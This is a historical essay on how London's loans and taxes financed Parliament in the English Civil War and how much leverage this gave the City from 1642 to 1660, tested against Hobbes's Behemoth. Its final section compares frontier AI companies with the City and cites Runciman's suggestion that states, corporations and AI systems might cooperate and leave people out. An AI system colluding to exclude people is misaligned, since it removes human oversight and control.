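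These ministers also did not preach revolution in 1640 and 1641. In one of the first sermons to the Long Parliament, Cornelius Burgess demanded that it remove idle and scandalous clergymen. In April 1641 Samuel Fairclough preached on Achan, an Israelite stoned to death for taking plunder. His target was plainly the king's minister, the Earl of Strafford, and not the king. Martinich finds that such ministers did not generally argue against Charles himself until 1642, when war was close, and that they usually followed plans that politicians had made.

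Hobbes had once been more sympathetic to complaints about the clergy. In a letter from Paris about a petition against bishops, he admitted that churchmen had committed an "abundance of abuses", though he doubted that the fault lay in having bishops. By 1668 he treated the complaints as a conspiracy. Charles had taken a similar view in August 1642, when he accused lecturers of preaching against his lawful power and his person.

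Martinich objects partly to the name Hobbes used, and "Puritan" would have been nearer the truth. He still thinks Hobbes was right to name discontented clergy as one cause of the war. Baxter similarly judged that very few preachers, perhaps one in a county, had stirred people up to war, but that many had made known their dislike of the king's religious policies.

Hobbes's mistake about dates is more serious, because he seems to have made it about London too. He assumed that the ministers had held their mid-war position before the war began. He also knew that London had paid for Parliament's armies, and he wrote as if its merchants had been disloyal from the start. Yet the City's government was still welcoming the king in November 1641. Since Hobbes was this wrong about the ministers, whom he discussed most, his few sentences on the merchants are not a safe guide.

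### Russell and Morrill

Two of the best-known modern explanations of the war do not rely on a merchant interest. Conrad Russell, in *The Causes of the English Civil War* (1990), stressed the weakness of the monarchy. The Crown's revenue had not kept up with a century of rising prices and war costs, and Parliament would not make up the difference. Charles also ruled three kingdoms with different churches. He could not afford to put down a rebellion in one of them, and his critics there could look for allies in another. Russell also cited religious division within England. He did not think England had been heading for civil war for generations.

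London matters in this explanation as a source of credit, which the king could not get when he needed it in 1640. Russell could accept that this was disastrous for Charles, and that the London crowds of the following winters made things worse, without supposing that the lenders wanted a war. They may simply have doubted that they would be repaid. Russell's account is close to Hobbes's remarks about the empty treasury, but it does not use the character of merchants as an explanation.

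John Morrill, Brenner's critic, called the Civil War "the last of the Wars of Religion" in *The Religious Context of the English Civil War* (1984). He argued that only religious grievances, not complaints about the king's legal powers or his interference in the counties, made people ready to fight. Charles had given way on the levies of the 1630s by the summer of 1641, and the people who still distrusted him enough to raise an army a year later were mostly those who wanted to change the Church.

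Morrill could accept that Londoners were vital to Parliament, as long as their religion explained their commitment. The petition of December 1640 to abolish bishops "root and branch" supports him, since Londoners sent it first and about a dozen counties followed with petitions on the subject. But the Londoners also complained in their petition that the bishops had driven clothiers and merchants to Holland, and that trade had gone with them. A cloth merchant's signature therefore does not show whether he was worried about his minister, his sales or both.

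### Starting the war and stopping it

These writers can all accept that London's money helped Parliament fight. They disagree about whether money explains why the war began or only why the king could not stop his opponents early.

The case for money as a cause is strong for 1640, because a king who could pay his army might have put off calling the Long Parliament. Hobbes and Russell agree on this, and Morrill could accept it too, although he would point out that the Scots had rebelled over a prayer book.

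In the summer of 1642 Charles was still poor, and he had lost London as well. If lack of money had decided everything, he would have had to give in, and there would have been no war. But nobles and gentlemen brought him men, horses and cash. Few of them had defended his policies in November 1640, but their opinion of Parliament had changed since then, and for many of them the attack on the bishops was an important reason. A civil war needs two sides that can pay for soldiers, so the king's poverty cannot by itself explain why the war happened.

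Money could still have helped to start the war if Parliament's leaders took the enormous risk of fighting in 1642 because they expected London to pay. In that case, the City's wealth affected their decision to fight as well as their chances of winning, even if no merchant had asked for a war. Whether this is true depends on how willingly Londoners were lending before the first battle, and on whether Parliament had reason to expect them to continue.

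## Who paid for Parliament's war, and how willingly

Londoners were lending to Parliament before the war began, though some of them thought the money was for Ireland. Historians have used company minutes, parish accounts and tax books to find out who paid once the war had begun, and how willingly. *The impact of the English Civil War on the economy of London* (Coates, 1997) examined what Parliament's taxes, loans and contracts did to the capital's trade. Downs used the records of the livery companies and parishes to trace the raising of men and money from 1642 to 1644.

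### Loans and gifts in 1642

In early June 1642 Parliament asked the livery companies to lend it £100,000 to fight the rebels in Ireland. Gurney, the royalist lord mayor, approved the orders. Each company's share depended on the stock of grain it kept. Parliament offered 8 per cent interest on the "public faith", a general promise to repay with no particular tax behind it.

The twelve leading companies paid £76,800, and the City expected the smaller ones to find the rest. The Grocers agreed to lend £9,000 at once. The Drapers and the Ironmongers protested that Common Hall, the meeting of all the liverymen, had no right to commit them, but agreed to help. The Drapers had to borrow £6,902 from forty-seven of their members and promised them £9,730 in return. The Clothworkers said they had never agreed to lend, and in December they and the Vintners still owed part of their shares.

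Some companies suspected that Parliament would spend their money in England. On 29 July the Ironmongers agreed to pay £2,400 "for the service of Ireland only". The day before, Parliament's committee for defence had asked the Irish Adventurers, who had invested in return for land to be confiscated in Ireland, to lend it £100,000 for use in England. The Adventurers agreed within three days. Downs takes the £100,000 to be the companies' money. He may have confused two sums, because the Adventurers had a fund of their own, but the Ironmongers clearly thought their money might be diverted. A company that lent for Ireland in June had not consented to a war against the king.

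In the Propositions of 10 June, Parliament declared that the king meant to make war on it and asked for money, plate and horses, again at 8 per cent on the public faith. It also promised 2s. 6d. a day for the upkeep of each horseman. Clarendon recalled that within ten days the treasurers at the Guildhall had hardly enough men to receive the plate or room to store it. Bulstrode Whitelocke, an MP, remembered poor women giving their wedding rings. One account book lists 3,757 horses, worth about £54,700 with their equipment, although many came from peers and MPs. Ann Sacheverill, a widow in Aldersgate Street, gave horses and arms worth £244 that autumn. *War loans* (People in Place, 2011) includes a list of householders who gave voluntarily in one central parish, All Hallows Honey Lane.

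Some of these gifts were less free than they look. At least twenty-one of the collectors in the central wards were captains in the trained bands, and it must have been awkward to refuse an officer at the door. In late August, when Parliament wanted the companies to lend weapons, Isaac Pennington, the new lord mayor, attended the Fishmongers' meeting. The Clothworkers, who had been slow with their cash, lent forty muskets and twenty pikes that month. Downs leaves open whether Pennington had persuaded them or whether old weapons were simply easier to part with than cash.

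On 13 September the Earl of Essex, Parliament's commander, wrote to Parliament and Common Council asking for another £100,000. Parliament printed a new appeal aimed at people who had not yet given. According to Coates, whom Downs follows here, the collectors had the money in four days. No later appeal in London went nearly as well.

### The twentieth part and the weekly assessment

By November Parliament had published the names of fifty-six people it was holding in custody for refusing to contribute. Parliament had objected when Charles did the same in the 1620s.

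On 26 November Parliament set up the Committee for the Advance of Money. It assessed people who had given nothing, or too little for their wealth, at a twentieth of their estates. The committee still called the payments loans, but it could punish anyone who did not pay. Its members included two men who had defied Charles over money, Samuel Vassall and Sir Thomas Soame. Charles had jailed Soame, an alderman, in 1640 for refusing to name people in his ward who could afford to lend to the Crown.

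The committee collected £72,007 in London by early 1643, more than a parliamentary subsidy had raised from all of England in 1628. This was less than half of what the assessors had demanded, with an average return of 47 per cent. Bread Street ward paid 72 per cent of its assessment, while Portsoken, on the eastern edge of the City, paid 26 per cent. Downs mapped the returns and found that the best payers lived close together in the centre and along the river, often in parishes with Puritan ministers. He cautiously infers that people nearer the Guildhall were more involved in politics.

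Downs's map has a drawback he does not discuss. The assessment book covers only people who had not already contributed enough, so a ward full of enthusiasts would have had few people left to assess. Coleman Street ward, where Pennington lived, returned 44 per cent. Downs attributes this to the ward's mixed population, which included royalists, but its keenest parliamentarians may have given in the summer and never appeared in the book. The returns are better evidence of how much the collectors could get from reluctant people than of where Parliament's supporters lived.

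Some people could not pay. Coates argues that the war caused a major economic crisis in London because the fighting disrupted the connections with the rest of the country on which the capital depended. He thinks the damage was limited because the disruption was partial and did not hit every branch of trade at once. Still, a shopkeeper whose customers were in royalist counties had less to give in 1643 than in 1642. In St Michael Queenhithe, one of the poorer parishes, sixty-nine people contributed £72 towards soldiers' pay at the end of December, and forty-nine contributed £58 on 1 March.

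In February 1643 Parliament introduced a tax, the weekly assessment, and set London's share at £10,000 a week out of about £34,000 for the whole country. Parliament did not promise to repay this money, but the tax made borrowing easier. In *A Declaration of the Lords and Commons* of 5 April, the two Houses promised to use the first money from the assessment to repay £40,000 that the lord mayor and aldermen had undertaken to advance for Essex's army. People who lent towards an earlier target of £60,000 had the same security, with 8 per cent interest. In June 1642 lenders had accepted the public faith alone, so Parliament's credit had probably weakened since then.

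The money came in slowly. In March collectors had still not brought in sums promised in January, according to orders published by British History Online. In May the Committee of Lords and Commons for Advance of Money sent the City's collectors back to people's houses to ask for three months of the assessment in one payment. The collectors were to report anyone who did not pay, so that other officers could seize goods. By September the committee was giving people two days to pay. Anyone who missed the deadline owed two further months, according to an order in British History Online's *Volume A 79*. But the committee excused John Dixon, a surgeon who had treated Essex's sick and wounded without charge.

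### Customs, seized estates and the excise

Customs brought in far more than any of these levies. Coates puts Parliament's customs receipts at £1,414,726 between July 1642 and June 1650, and considers customs the largest tax that London paid in the 1640s. The figure is very weak evidence of loyalty, because a merchant who landed goods in the port of London had to pay whoever held the customs house, just as he had paid the king's customs farmers before the war.

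Parliament also took the estates of people who supported the king, a process called sequestration. It raised £33,268 this way in London, more than anywhere else except Suffolk. Sir Nicholas Crispe, a prominent member of the Salters' Company, was among those who lost their property. Hobbes wrote that the king's enemies commanded London's purses, but he did not mention that some of those purses belonged to royalists.

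The excise was the newest tax and one of the most unpopular. John Pym first proposed it in March 1643, but the Commons voted it down. In May they agreed to a shilling on each barrel of beer and a farthing a pound on raisins, figs and currants. Parliament approved a general excise in July and had it working by September, at about 5 per cent on many imported goods. The Brewers and Butchers demonstrated against it. In January 1644 Parliament extended it to meat and salt, and London's butchers could not slaughter an animal without a ticket as proof of payment. A third of the proceeds was meant for people who had supplied Parliament with food, carts and other goods on credit.

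By some estimates, Londoners paid half of the excise. Downs calls the excise the lifeblood of Parliament's war effort, above any other source. That is hard to reconcile with Coates's figures for London, where customs brought in more. In the country as a whole, the assessment also seems to have raised more than the excise. The excise was important mainly because beer drinkers paid it even if they owned little land and imported nothing.

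Hobbes thought that merchants had gone to war to escape taxes. If so, they ended up with much heavier ones. Charles had asked the whole country for about £200,000 a year in ship money. At £10,000 a week, Parliament was asking London alone for that much every twenty weeks, on top of customs and excise. Nationally, average yearly spending on land forces rose from under £100,000 for most of the early part of the century to over £700,000 in the 1640s and 1650s, according to Coster's (2000) review of James Scott Wheeler's 1999 study of how England paid for its armed forces. In 1645 Parliament began to levy about £53,000 a month for its New Model Army, roughly the value of one 1628 subsidy every month.

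The clearest example is Vassall, who refused to pay the king's duty on currants and fifteen years later belonged to a House of Commons that taxed them. He would have answered that Parliament had now consented. Most Londoners had no such part in the decision, and the royalist songwriters of 1644 had ample grounds for mocking the citizen as a "great tax-bearing Mule".

### Peace petitions and the last company loan

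Many Londoners wanted the war to stop. In December 1642 about three hundred of them carried torches to Haberdashers' Hall, where the Committee for the Advance of Money met, to demand support for a peace petition. Soon afterwards a crowd backing another petition fought its opponents at the Guildhall and barricaded itself inside until the trained bands brought up two cannon. The petitioners warned of bloodshed, famine and lost trade. Downs counted nearly 1,400 signatures on the surviving copies, though the petitioners' enemies claimed that one man in Cheapside signed under threat of losing an ear.

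People also resisted the taxes directly. In March 1643 a royalist newsbook reported that one of Parliament's captains had broken up a protest in Southwark by nearly a thousand apprentices against the twentieth part. The newsbook was hostile to Parliament, but the low returns make the anger believable.

Those who wanted a harder war also overestimated their support. In the summer of 1643 Pennington's allies planned a "general rising", a volunteer army of 10,000 men under Sir William Waller that would be independent of Essex. Londoners petitioned for it in large numbers, but few enlisted. The diarist Sir Simonds D'Ewes counted only about three hundred recruits after almost a week, and the royalists put the number at about six hundred by 8 August. When Essex marched to relieve Gloucester later that month, Parliament authorised him to conscript 2,000 men in and around London.

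Parliament nearly chose to negotiate. On 5 August the Commons voted by 94 to 65 to consider peace proposals from the Lords. Militants then spread a paper calling on the City's "wel affected" to march on Westminster. Common Council petitioned against the proposals, and Pennington took his seat in the Commons to vote. On 7 August, with a crowd outside and many members staying away, the House rejected the proposals by 88 to 81. Over the next two days women with white ribbons in their hats came to the doors of the Commons and shouted for peace, until Waller's cavalry drove them off. Reported deaths range from three to ten.

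On 11 August, two days after the cavalry charge, Common Council asked the livery companies to lend £50,000, again at 8 per cent. The companies had not yet been repaid for their 1642 loan. The Clothworkers and the Skinners sold plate to pay. The Goldsmiths were ready to sell theirs too, but John Wollaston, a member who was about to become lord mayor, borrowed the best pieces for his year in office. The Vintners already owed £7,000. Facing the seizure of their property, they asked who would look after the orphans' money they held in trust if the company collapsed. The Ironmongers invited the lord mayor to inspect their books, which showed debts of £6,994, and the Committee for the Advance of Money eventually demanded a list of their members' names.

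At the end of September the companies still owed £20,000 of the £50,000. Parliament began repaying them only in May 1645, when a few received a third of what they had lent. Downs found that it never again managed to borrow from them for the war. He is rightly wary of inferring political loyalties from these minutes, since a company that pleaded poverty might have been royalist or simply poor.

A few lenders lent by choice, for ordinary business reasons. Robert Campion lent one company its entire £250 share, probably with money he had withdrawn from the East India Company, because he expected a better return. The Merchant Adventurers, the cloth exporters whom Brenner counted among the Crown's dependants, lent Parliament about £90,000 in 1641 and 1642. In October 1643 Parliament asked them for £30,000 more for the navy.

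Ward (2024), reviewing Downs's later book on the subject in *Jordan S. Downs. Civil War London*, thinks Downs has moved the history of wartime London beyond Pearl's account of a radical elite by showing that Parliament could not have mobilised London without humble Londoners. The evidence on money supports the view that the City's leaders needed ordinary people's money, but by 1643 many ordinary Londoners paid because the collectors would otherwise take their goods.

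### The king's money

Charles relied on gifts at first. In June 1642 eighteen peers, including his two sons, promised him a total of £940. By then 150 MPs had pledged over £8,000 and nearly two hundred horses to Parliament. Charles did better once he had left for the north and the Midlands. Noblemen and gentlemen raised regiments at their own expense, and the Earl of Worcester, one of the richest men in the country, gave and lent him very large sums. Colleges at Oxford and Cambridge sent money and plate. In January 1643 Charles asked the Oxford colleges for their remaining plate to melt down at the mint he had set up in the city, and promised to repay them. Oxford was his headquarters by then, so the colleges had about as little freedom to refuse as a London householder facing a captain of the trained bands.

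As the gifts ran out, the king turned to regular taxes too. His commissioners divided the counties he held among the garrisons, and village constables collected a "contribution" for each garrison. He also copied Parliament's excise, but too late for it to bring in much. His supporters had good reason to burn their accounts when they lost, and many of the records are gone, so nobody can compare his total income with Parliament's.

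The loss of London's customs is easier to measure. Customs had been Charles's largest single source of revenue, and Parliament's customs receipts averaged about £177,000 a year over eight years. Charles kept some duties from the ports he controlled, such as Newcastle and later Bristol. The Battlefields Trust stresses that Parliament's hold on London denied the city's resources to the king. He would have lost London's customs even if Londoners had never lent Parliament any money.

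### The cost of an army of 15,000

Essex took about 15,000 men to relieve Gloucester in August 1643. Suppose 12,000 of them were infantry at the usual 8d. a day, and 3,000 were cavalry at the 2s. 6d. that Parliament had offered in the Propositions. The infantry would cost £400 a day and the cavalry £375. Four weeks at these rates would come to £21,700, not counting officers' pay, food, guns or fresh horses.

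London's weekly assessment should have produced £40,000 in four weeks. If collectors raised only 47 per cent of that, as they had with the twentieth part, they would have had £18,800. Customs would have added about £13,600 at the average rate for the whole period, but that figure is probably too high for 1643, when trade was bad. Much of the customs money also went to the navy. On these assumptions, London's two main taxes came to about £32,400, enough to pay the men and leave roughly £10,000 for everything else.

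A complete army cost far more than its soldiers' wages. The notes to *Military Finance and the Earl of Essex's Infantry in 1642* (2010) use a figure of £30,000 a week for Essex's first army, which was larger than the one he took to Gloucester. Four weeks at that rate is £120,000, nearly four times what the two taxes would yield. The entire twentieth part would have paid for less than three weeks. London could keep a modest army in the field for a time, but Parliament also had garrisons, a navy and forces under other commanders, and it could not have paid for all of these without money from the rest of the country.

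### How much Londoners gave by choice

London's most nearly voluntary contributions were the money and horses people brought in during the summer and autumn of 1642. The horses in the account book and September's £100,000 come to about £155,000, some of it from outside London, and the summer's plate and cash would add a good deal more. Parliament asked the livery companies for another £150,000 in 1642 and 1643, and they lent most of it, under varying degrees of pressure. Customs, the assessment and the excise were compulsory, and customs alone brought in about nine times the £155,000 over the eight years to 1650.

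Most of what London paid was therefore tax, and Parliament collected nearly all of it after Gurney had lost the mayoralty. A royalist government in control of the same port could have collected the same customs. This counts against Hobbes's view that the money showed what merchants wanted, but his more careful phrase about the king's enemies having command of the purses still describes the position from 1643 onwards quite well.

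But the voluntary money came first, when Parliament had no working tax system. The weekly assessment began in February 1643 and the excise that September. If Londoners had kept their plate in June 1642, Parliament would have had to create an army and the taxes to pay for it at the same time, with the king's forces already in the field. A fairly small number of enthusiasts could therefore have a much greater effect than their share of the total suggests.

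### The outbreak, the stalemate and the victory

Parliament's leaders had reason to expect that London would pay, because the plate had been arriving for two months before Charles raised his standard on 22 August. Little of it had yet gone to pay soldiers, since the army's deputy treasurer had received only £5,000 from the Propositions by 4 August. Even so, *Military Finance and the Earl of Essex's Infantry in 1642*, which compares what the foot soldiers received with what they needed, finds that Parliament paid them in full from August until the end of October. This support probably led Pym and his friends to take a greater risk, but it did not cause the war by itself, since Charles found soldiers without London.

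Money did not decide the first battle either. Neither side won at Edgehill on 23 October, where Essex's infantry had its full pay and the king's men were also well paid, although short of weapons.

London mattered most in preventing an early royal victory. After Edgehill the king marched on the capital, and on 13 November his army of perhaps 13,000 faced about 24,000 men at Turnham Green, just west of the city. Londoners had come out with the trained bands, and carts followed with food and beer. Charles withdrew and never again had so good a chance of taking the capital. In August 1643 six London regiments marched with Essex to save Gloucester, the last parliamentarian stronghold between the king's western army and London. On both occasions Parliament needed not only money but also men from London who could turn out within days. Without these men, the king might well have won before the new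 taxes began to bring in money.

The case is weaker for the final victory. In early 1644 a Scottish army entered the war on Parliament's side, and London sent out fewer soldiers that year than before. Even with the excise and the assessment in place, Parliament paid its main army badly. Robinson once thought the new taxes had improved matters, but now accepts Tom Crawshaw's finding that the finances of Essex's army were worse than ever in 1644. The taxes Wheeler studied paid for the New Model Army, which defeated the king in 1645 and 1646, and they fell on every county Parliament controlled. London still paid more than any other place. Downs calls London the single greatest reason for Parliament's success, which seems right for 1642 and 1643 but rather generous for later years.

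## Whether paying for the war gave the City control, 1646 to 1660

After the victory of 1646, which London had helped to pay for, the City's leaders expected a say in the peace. Hobbes writes that merchants are the first to encourage a rebellion and the first to repent, deceived by the men who command their strength. This implies that the City's leaders were bound to be disappointed. The events that test his remark are in the third and fourth dialogues of *Behemoth*, which Project Gutenberg reprints from an older edition than Tönnies's.

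### The City and the army's arrears, 1646 to June 1647

In May 1646 Common Council, which Presbyterians now led, asked Parliament for a strict national church, the suppression of the sects and an early peace with the king. These Presbyterians were not former royalists. According to De Krey's *London and the Restoration, 1659-1683*, their leading merchants were well established in the Levant and East India companies but had successfully challenged the City's former rulers earlier in the decade. This fits poorly with Brenner's view that company merchants usually backed the king.

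The New Model Army blocked the settlement they wanted. Many of its soldiers were Independents or belonged to sects, and Londoners were still paying taxes for it after the fighting had ended. Parliament could not disband it while a Scottish army occupied the north. Londoners therefore lent £200,000 to pay the Scots to leave, as The History of London's *Towards the second Civil War* recounts.

The lenders were also trying to recover their earlier loans. Anyone to whom Parliament already owed money on the public faith could lend the same amount again, and Parliament would then secure both debts on land it had taken from the bishops. A creditor who wanted security for his first loan had to make a second, and repayment of both then depended on Parliament surviving and keeping the bishops' land.

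In March 1647 the City asked Parliament to disperse the army. Parliament ordered a reduction and let the City replace its militia committee and remove the extremists. But Parliament owed money to the soldiers as well as to the City. RAPC Association's *Notes on Army Pay 1642 to 1711* puts the infantry's pay at 18 weeks in arrears and the cavalry's at 42. Parliament wanted to send 12,000 men to Ireland and offered six weeks' pay, a third of what it owed the infantry and a seventh of what it owed the cavalry.

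At 8d. a day, 18 weeks' arrears came to £4 4s. for a foot soldier. At the New Model's rate of 2s. a day, 42 weeks' arrears came to £29 8s. for a cavalryman. At the army's official strength of 14,400 foot and 6,600 horse, Parliament would have owed these men about £255,000, not counting officers and dragoons. Six weeks' pay for them would have cost about £48,000. The full £255,000 was not much more than Londoners had just lent to get rid of the Scots, though Parliament also owed money to its other forces.

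The soldiers had other grievances besides arrears. In *Ian Gentles on The New Model Army*, an interview in Aspects of History, the historian says that lack of pay explains very little of the army's radicalism, because Parliament had paid it almost in full for the six months before April 1647. Most of the debt was therefore older. Gentles still considers Parliament's failure to guarantee the old arrears an important cause of discontent. The soldiers also wanted indemnity, which was legal protection for wartime acts such as taking horses. If they went home without either, they would have no way to make Parliament provide it.

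On 5 June, near Newmarket, the New Model Army resolved not to disband until Parliament had dealt with its grievances, according to History Today's *New Model Army Sign Solemn Engagement*. Soldiers had already taken the king from Parliament's custody.

The City then tried to find the money. In a letter printed in Linguistic DNA's *Severall Letters sent from his Excellency Sir Thomas Fairfax*, the army's commander and his officers acknowledged Common Council's "extraordinary endeavours" to pay the army and to stop new enlistments in London of men to oppose it. They blamed those enlistments on a few members of the City's militia, acting without the rest.

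### The City's surrender, August 1647

Hobbes compares the struggle of 1647 to a game in which Parliament's best cards were the City and the king. The army had taken the king and also wanted control of the London militia, which Parliament had put under a committee of citizens in May. In July, under pressure from the army, Parliament gave the command to men the army preferred. On 26 July a crowd of apprentices and disbanded soldiers forced Parliament to reverse this, and the Speakers and some members of both Houses fled to the army.

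The members who remained sided with the City. British History Online's *House of Commons Journal Volume 5* records that on 1 August the Commons ordered the printing of an ordinance that enlarged the militia's powers. They also approved an order for the City's declaration to be read in churches. Londoners manned the fortifications around the capital, and in Hobbes's account the soldiers were eager to fight.

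Hobbes says that a treacherous officer let a small party of the army through the defences at Southwark, and that the aldermen, "their hearts failing them", gave in. They surrendered the militia, the forts, the Tower and its weapons, and abandoned eleven Presbyterian MPs whom the army had accused. On 6 August Sir Thomas Fairfax led his men into the City wearing laurel. *An Army so Provoked?*, an article on the army's radical language, says that many residents did not welcome them.

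The army's friends demolished the fortifications and split the militia of London, Westminster and Southwark into separate forces. On 2 September Parliament named a new militia committee for the City. It also imprisoned the lord mayor, Sir John Gayer, who had sat on the militia committee of 1642.

B finds it strange that the aldermen gave way so quickly even though they had an army of their own. A replies with his attack on rich tradesmen, but then says that the aldermen seem to have taken "the wisest course", since only submission was sure to save their goods. This assessment is fair, but it doesn't fit his claim about deception. The City's leaders had distrusted the army for months and had asked Parliament to disperse it, and they gave way because they understood what it could do to them.

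### Lenders, soldiers and commanders

The City may have misjudged how much control Parliament would have over its own army. Londoners paid taxes and made loans to Parliament, which employed the New Model Army and appointed its general. The general and his officers commanded the men. The City could hurt Parliament by refusing a new loan, but this gave it no authority over soldiers already in the field.

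Past loans weakened the City's position further. A creditor wants his debtor to stay solvent, so a Londoner with a claim on the bishops' lands had good reason to accept any government that would honour it. The soldiers were also owed money, but they had weapons and could take it. When Londoners withheld taxes to get rid of the army, the arrears grew, and the soldiers had another reason to stay together and march on London. Their commanders could then decide which debts the government paid first.

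In the fourth dialogue, B says that people who keep an army they cannot master are as subject to it as a man who keeps a lion in his house. He is talking about the Parliament of 1659, but the comparison applies equally well to 1647.

### From the second war to the king's execution

The City had a chance to change sides in 1648. Royalists rose in Wales, Kent and Essex, the army left London to fight them, and Parliament gave the City back its militia. B thinks that the Londoners could easily have overpowered first Parliament and then Fairfax's 8,000 men. A agrees, but says that the City "was never good at venturing" and that the citizens wanted a king under them, not over them. When the Earl of Norwich brought his Kentish royalists to Blackheath and asked the City to let them through, it refused, and most of his men deserted.

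Men in Kent were already in arms for a settlement with the king while London kept its gates shut, so the City was not the first to repent. Hobbes puts this down mainly to timidity. But the City's leaders wanted Charles back on conditions, and a royalist victory would have brought him back without any and endangered every loan secured on the bishops' lands.

Parliament resumed negotiations with the king that autumn. According to The History of London, the army declared at the end of November that Parliament must be dissolved, and Fairfax marched into London again and ordered the immediate payment of a large sum. On 6 December soldiers at the door of the Commons kept out or arrested members who opposed the army. The City had tried to keep money from the army, and on 8 December soldiers took money from treasuries in the City, including the one at Weavers' Hall, because London had not paid its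 arrears of tax.

The City's government changed in the same weeks. According to De Krey, new qualifications for office produced an unprecedented turnover on Common Council. Hobbes says the fanatics, with the army's support, packed the council and had it petition for justice against the king. He adds that "Tichborne, the mayor" delivered the petition, "involving the city in the regicide".

Hobbes is wrong again in making Robert Tichborne lord mayor at the time. Tichborne presented the petition, but he did not become lord mayor until 1656. The lord mayor in January 1649 was Abraham Reynardson, a Levant and East India merchant, who refused to put the petition to a vote and walked out of the meeting. Parliament later removed him from office and imprisoned him for refusing to proclaim the abolition of the monarchy. Hobbes's mistake implicates the City's chief magistrate in the king's death on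 30 January, although Reynardson had tried to obstruct the petition.

### The merchants who gained after 1649

The army's victory did benefit some merchants. In De Krey's account, colonial traders, largely those Brenner calls "new merchants", pushed aside the Presbyterian company merchants and took over the City's leadership. In February 1649 Parliament let any ten common councillors demand a meeting and abolished the aldermen's veto over by-laws. Common Council normally met five or six times a year, but in 1649 it met more than thirty times.

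Besides the Dutch war, the new leaders supported the Navigation Act of 1651, which required goods from Asia, Africa and America to come to England in English or colonial ships and so excluded Dutch carriers. The City as a body also benefited. An old history of London on British History Online says that Parliament gave it Richmond Park, several houses and £1,000 for the poor. Oliver Cromwell received plate worth £300 and a purse of 200 gold pieces.

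But these merchants gained their position because soldiers had removed their rivals and the government needed whatever supporters it could find in London, not because they had lent money. The government also depended less on lenders, because it could sell the Crown's lands and let soldiers exchange their claims to back pay for some of that land. When Cromwell used troops to close the Rump in 1653, the new merchants could only protest.

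### The tax refusal of 1659 to 1660

The City's next chance came after Cromwell's death. The army overthrew his son Richard in April 1659, recalled the Rump in May and expelled it again in October. War with Spain had damaged trade since 1655, and money was scarce. De Krey thinks any government would have struggled to collect taxes, but the City's opposition was also political. By the end of 1659 it was refusing to pay taxes, encouraging other towns to do the same and preparing to defend itself by force if necessary.

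The generals could not get out of trouble by seizing what they needed, as they had in 1648. They sent John Lambert north to stop George Monck, who commanded the army in Scotland and opposed their coup. According to Hobbes, Lambert's men lacked money and knew the officers in London had "neither authority nor strength to levy money". They lived off the people of the northern counties, who hated them for it. Monck had obtained a modest sum from the Scots. The generals dared not send troops against risings in the west because they feared the City, and they could not afford to raise more troops. Lambert's army deserted him, and the Rump returned on 26 December.

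Samuel Pepys, then a young government clerk, noted in January that the new Common Council "do speak very high" and had sent its sword-bearer to ask Monck for a free Parliament, meaning a newly elected or complete one (Standard Ebooks, *January 1659–60*). On 1 February, soldiers whom the Rump had ordered out of London to make room for Monck's men refused to leave without their pay. Pepys heard that if Parliament did not pay them, they would "go where they might have it, and that was the City" (quoted in Past Tense, *Today in London's radical history*, 2016). So even when the City withheld taxes, it still risked being plundered by unpaid soldiers.

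When the City refused to pay its share of a national tax of £100,000 a month, the Rump turned to Monck. British History Online's *House of Commons Journal Volume 7* records the Rump's orders of 9 February 1660. Troops were to occupy the City and reduce it to obedience, remove the posts and chains that could block its streets, destroy its gates and portcullises, and arrest eleven named citizens, including an alderman.

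Monck arrested all but two of the men and had the posts and chains removed. But he wrote from the Guildhall that he had left the gates alone because breaking them would probably anger the citizens. The Diary of Samuel Pepys, an online edition with readers' notes, reproduces his letter. That afternoon the House repeated its order, declared Common Council void and planned a new one, for which it would set the membership qualifications. Monck then broke the gates, and Hobbes calls this Monck's last service to the Rump.

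Two days later Monck was back in the City and had declared for a free Parliament. Pepys wrote in *Saturday 11 February 1659/60* that he counted thirty-one bonfires from one bridge that night, and that people roasted rumps of meat in the streets. On 21 February Monck's soldiers let the members excluded in 1648 back into the Commons, where 73 of them outnumbered 18 Rumpers. An annotation in The Diary of Samuel Pepys reports the claim that Monck had assured the government the night before that no such attempt would be made. The restored Parliament called elections, and the Parliament that met in April invited Charles II home. The City sent the new king a gift of £10,000.

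### Whether the refusal decided anything

Hobbes gives the credit to Monck. In his account, Monck knew from the start that the City and the country wanted the king, and hid his purpose until he reached London. B calls the march the greatest stratagem in history. If Hobbes's account is true, the tax refusal gave Monck an opportunity but did not change his mind. But Hobbes had reason to flatter Monck, who was a duke and still alive in 1668. Nobody can be sure what Monck intended in January 1660.

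Other facts suggest the City had no real control. Its refusal did not protect its gates, its councillors or its right to elect them. If Monck had gone on obeying the Rump, the City would probably have been as helpless as in December 1648.

But the Rump needed Monck to act against the City because it could not pay or trust its own soldiers, and the refusal made that weakness worse. Monck also had an army to pay. He could serve a small, unpopular assembly that had no money, or join a city that could lend to a government it liked and was willing to fight one it disliked. Londoners could therefore influence his choice without commanding his soldiers.

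I think the City's refusal to pay mattered in 1660, but only because the army had already split. In 1648 the soldiers were united, they could seize the City's cash, and the Crown's lands were still there to sell. By 1660 rival generals were competing for support, and the assets that were easiest to sell had gone. Pepys recorded in his *Diary* that by March people thought the City's militia was strong enough that even Monck could do little against it.

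Hobbes is surprisingly sympathetic to the refusal. He says that the citizens "could not be brought to give their money to their enemies", and does not accuse them of greed or ignorance. He can say this consistently because he did not regard the Rump as a lawful sovereign. But it undermines his claim that merchants are naturally hostile to taxes, since here he accepts that they refused because of who was asking and what the money was for.

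The army lasted only a few months after the king's return. Appleby writes in *Cromwell's Whelps* that by the end the soldiers wanted little more than their arrears and indemnity, as many of them had in 1647. This time the government found the money, and Monck paid them off and sent them home.

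## Whether frontier AI companies could play the City's part in a political crisis

Frontier AI companies are the private companies, such as Anthropic and OpenAI, that build and control the most capable AI models. Hobbes had no theory of technology, and comparing these companies with the City of 1642 extends his argument in *Behemoth* well beyond anything he wrote. Nobody seems to have published such a comparison.

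The closest work is David Runciman's *The Handover* (2023), which starts from *Leviathan* and its image of the state as an automaton built out of people. Runciman argues that states and corporations are artificial agents that people made long before AI, and he expects them to fight increasingly hard over who controls AI. Blake Smith, reviewing the book for Literary Review, summarises him as saying that states and corporations will be our best means of restraining AI. Runciman also raises the darker possibility that states, corporations and AI systems will cooperate and leave people out.

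Runciman is mainly interested in what kind of thing a state or a company is. The London case raises a narrower question about how much bargaining power private owners have when a government needs what they own and people disagree about who the government is. The most useful recent evidence comes from a dispute between Anthropic and the US Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War.

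### Anthropic and the Defense Department, 2025 to 2026

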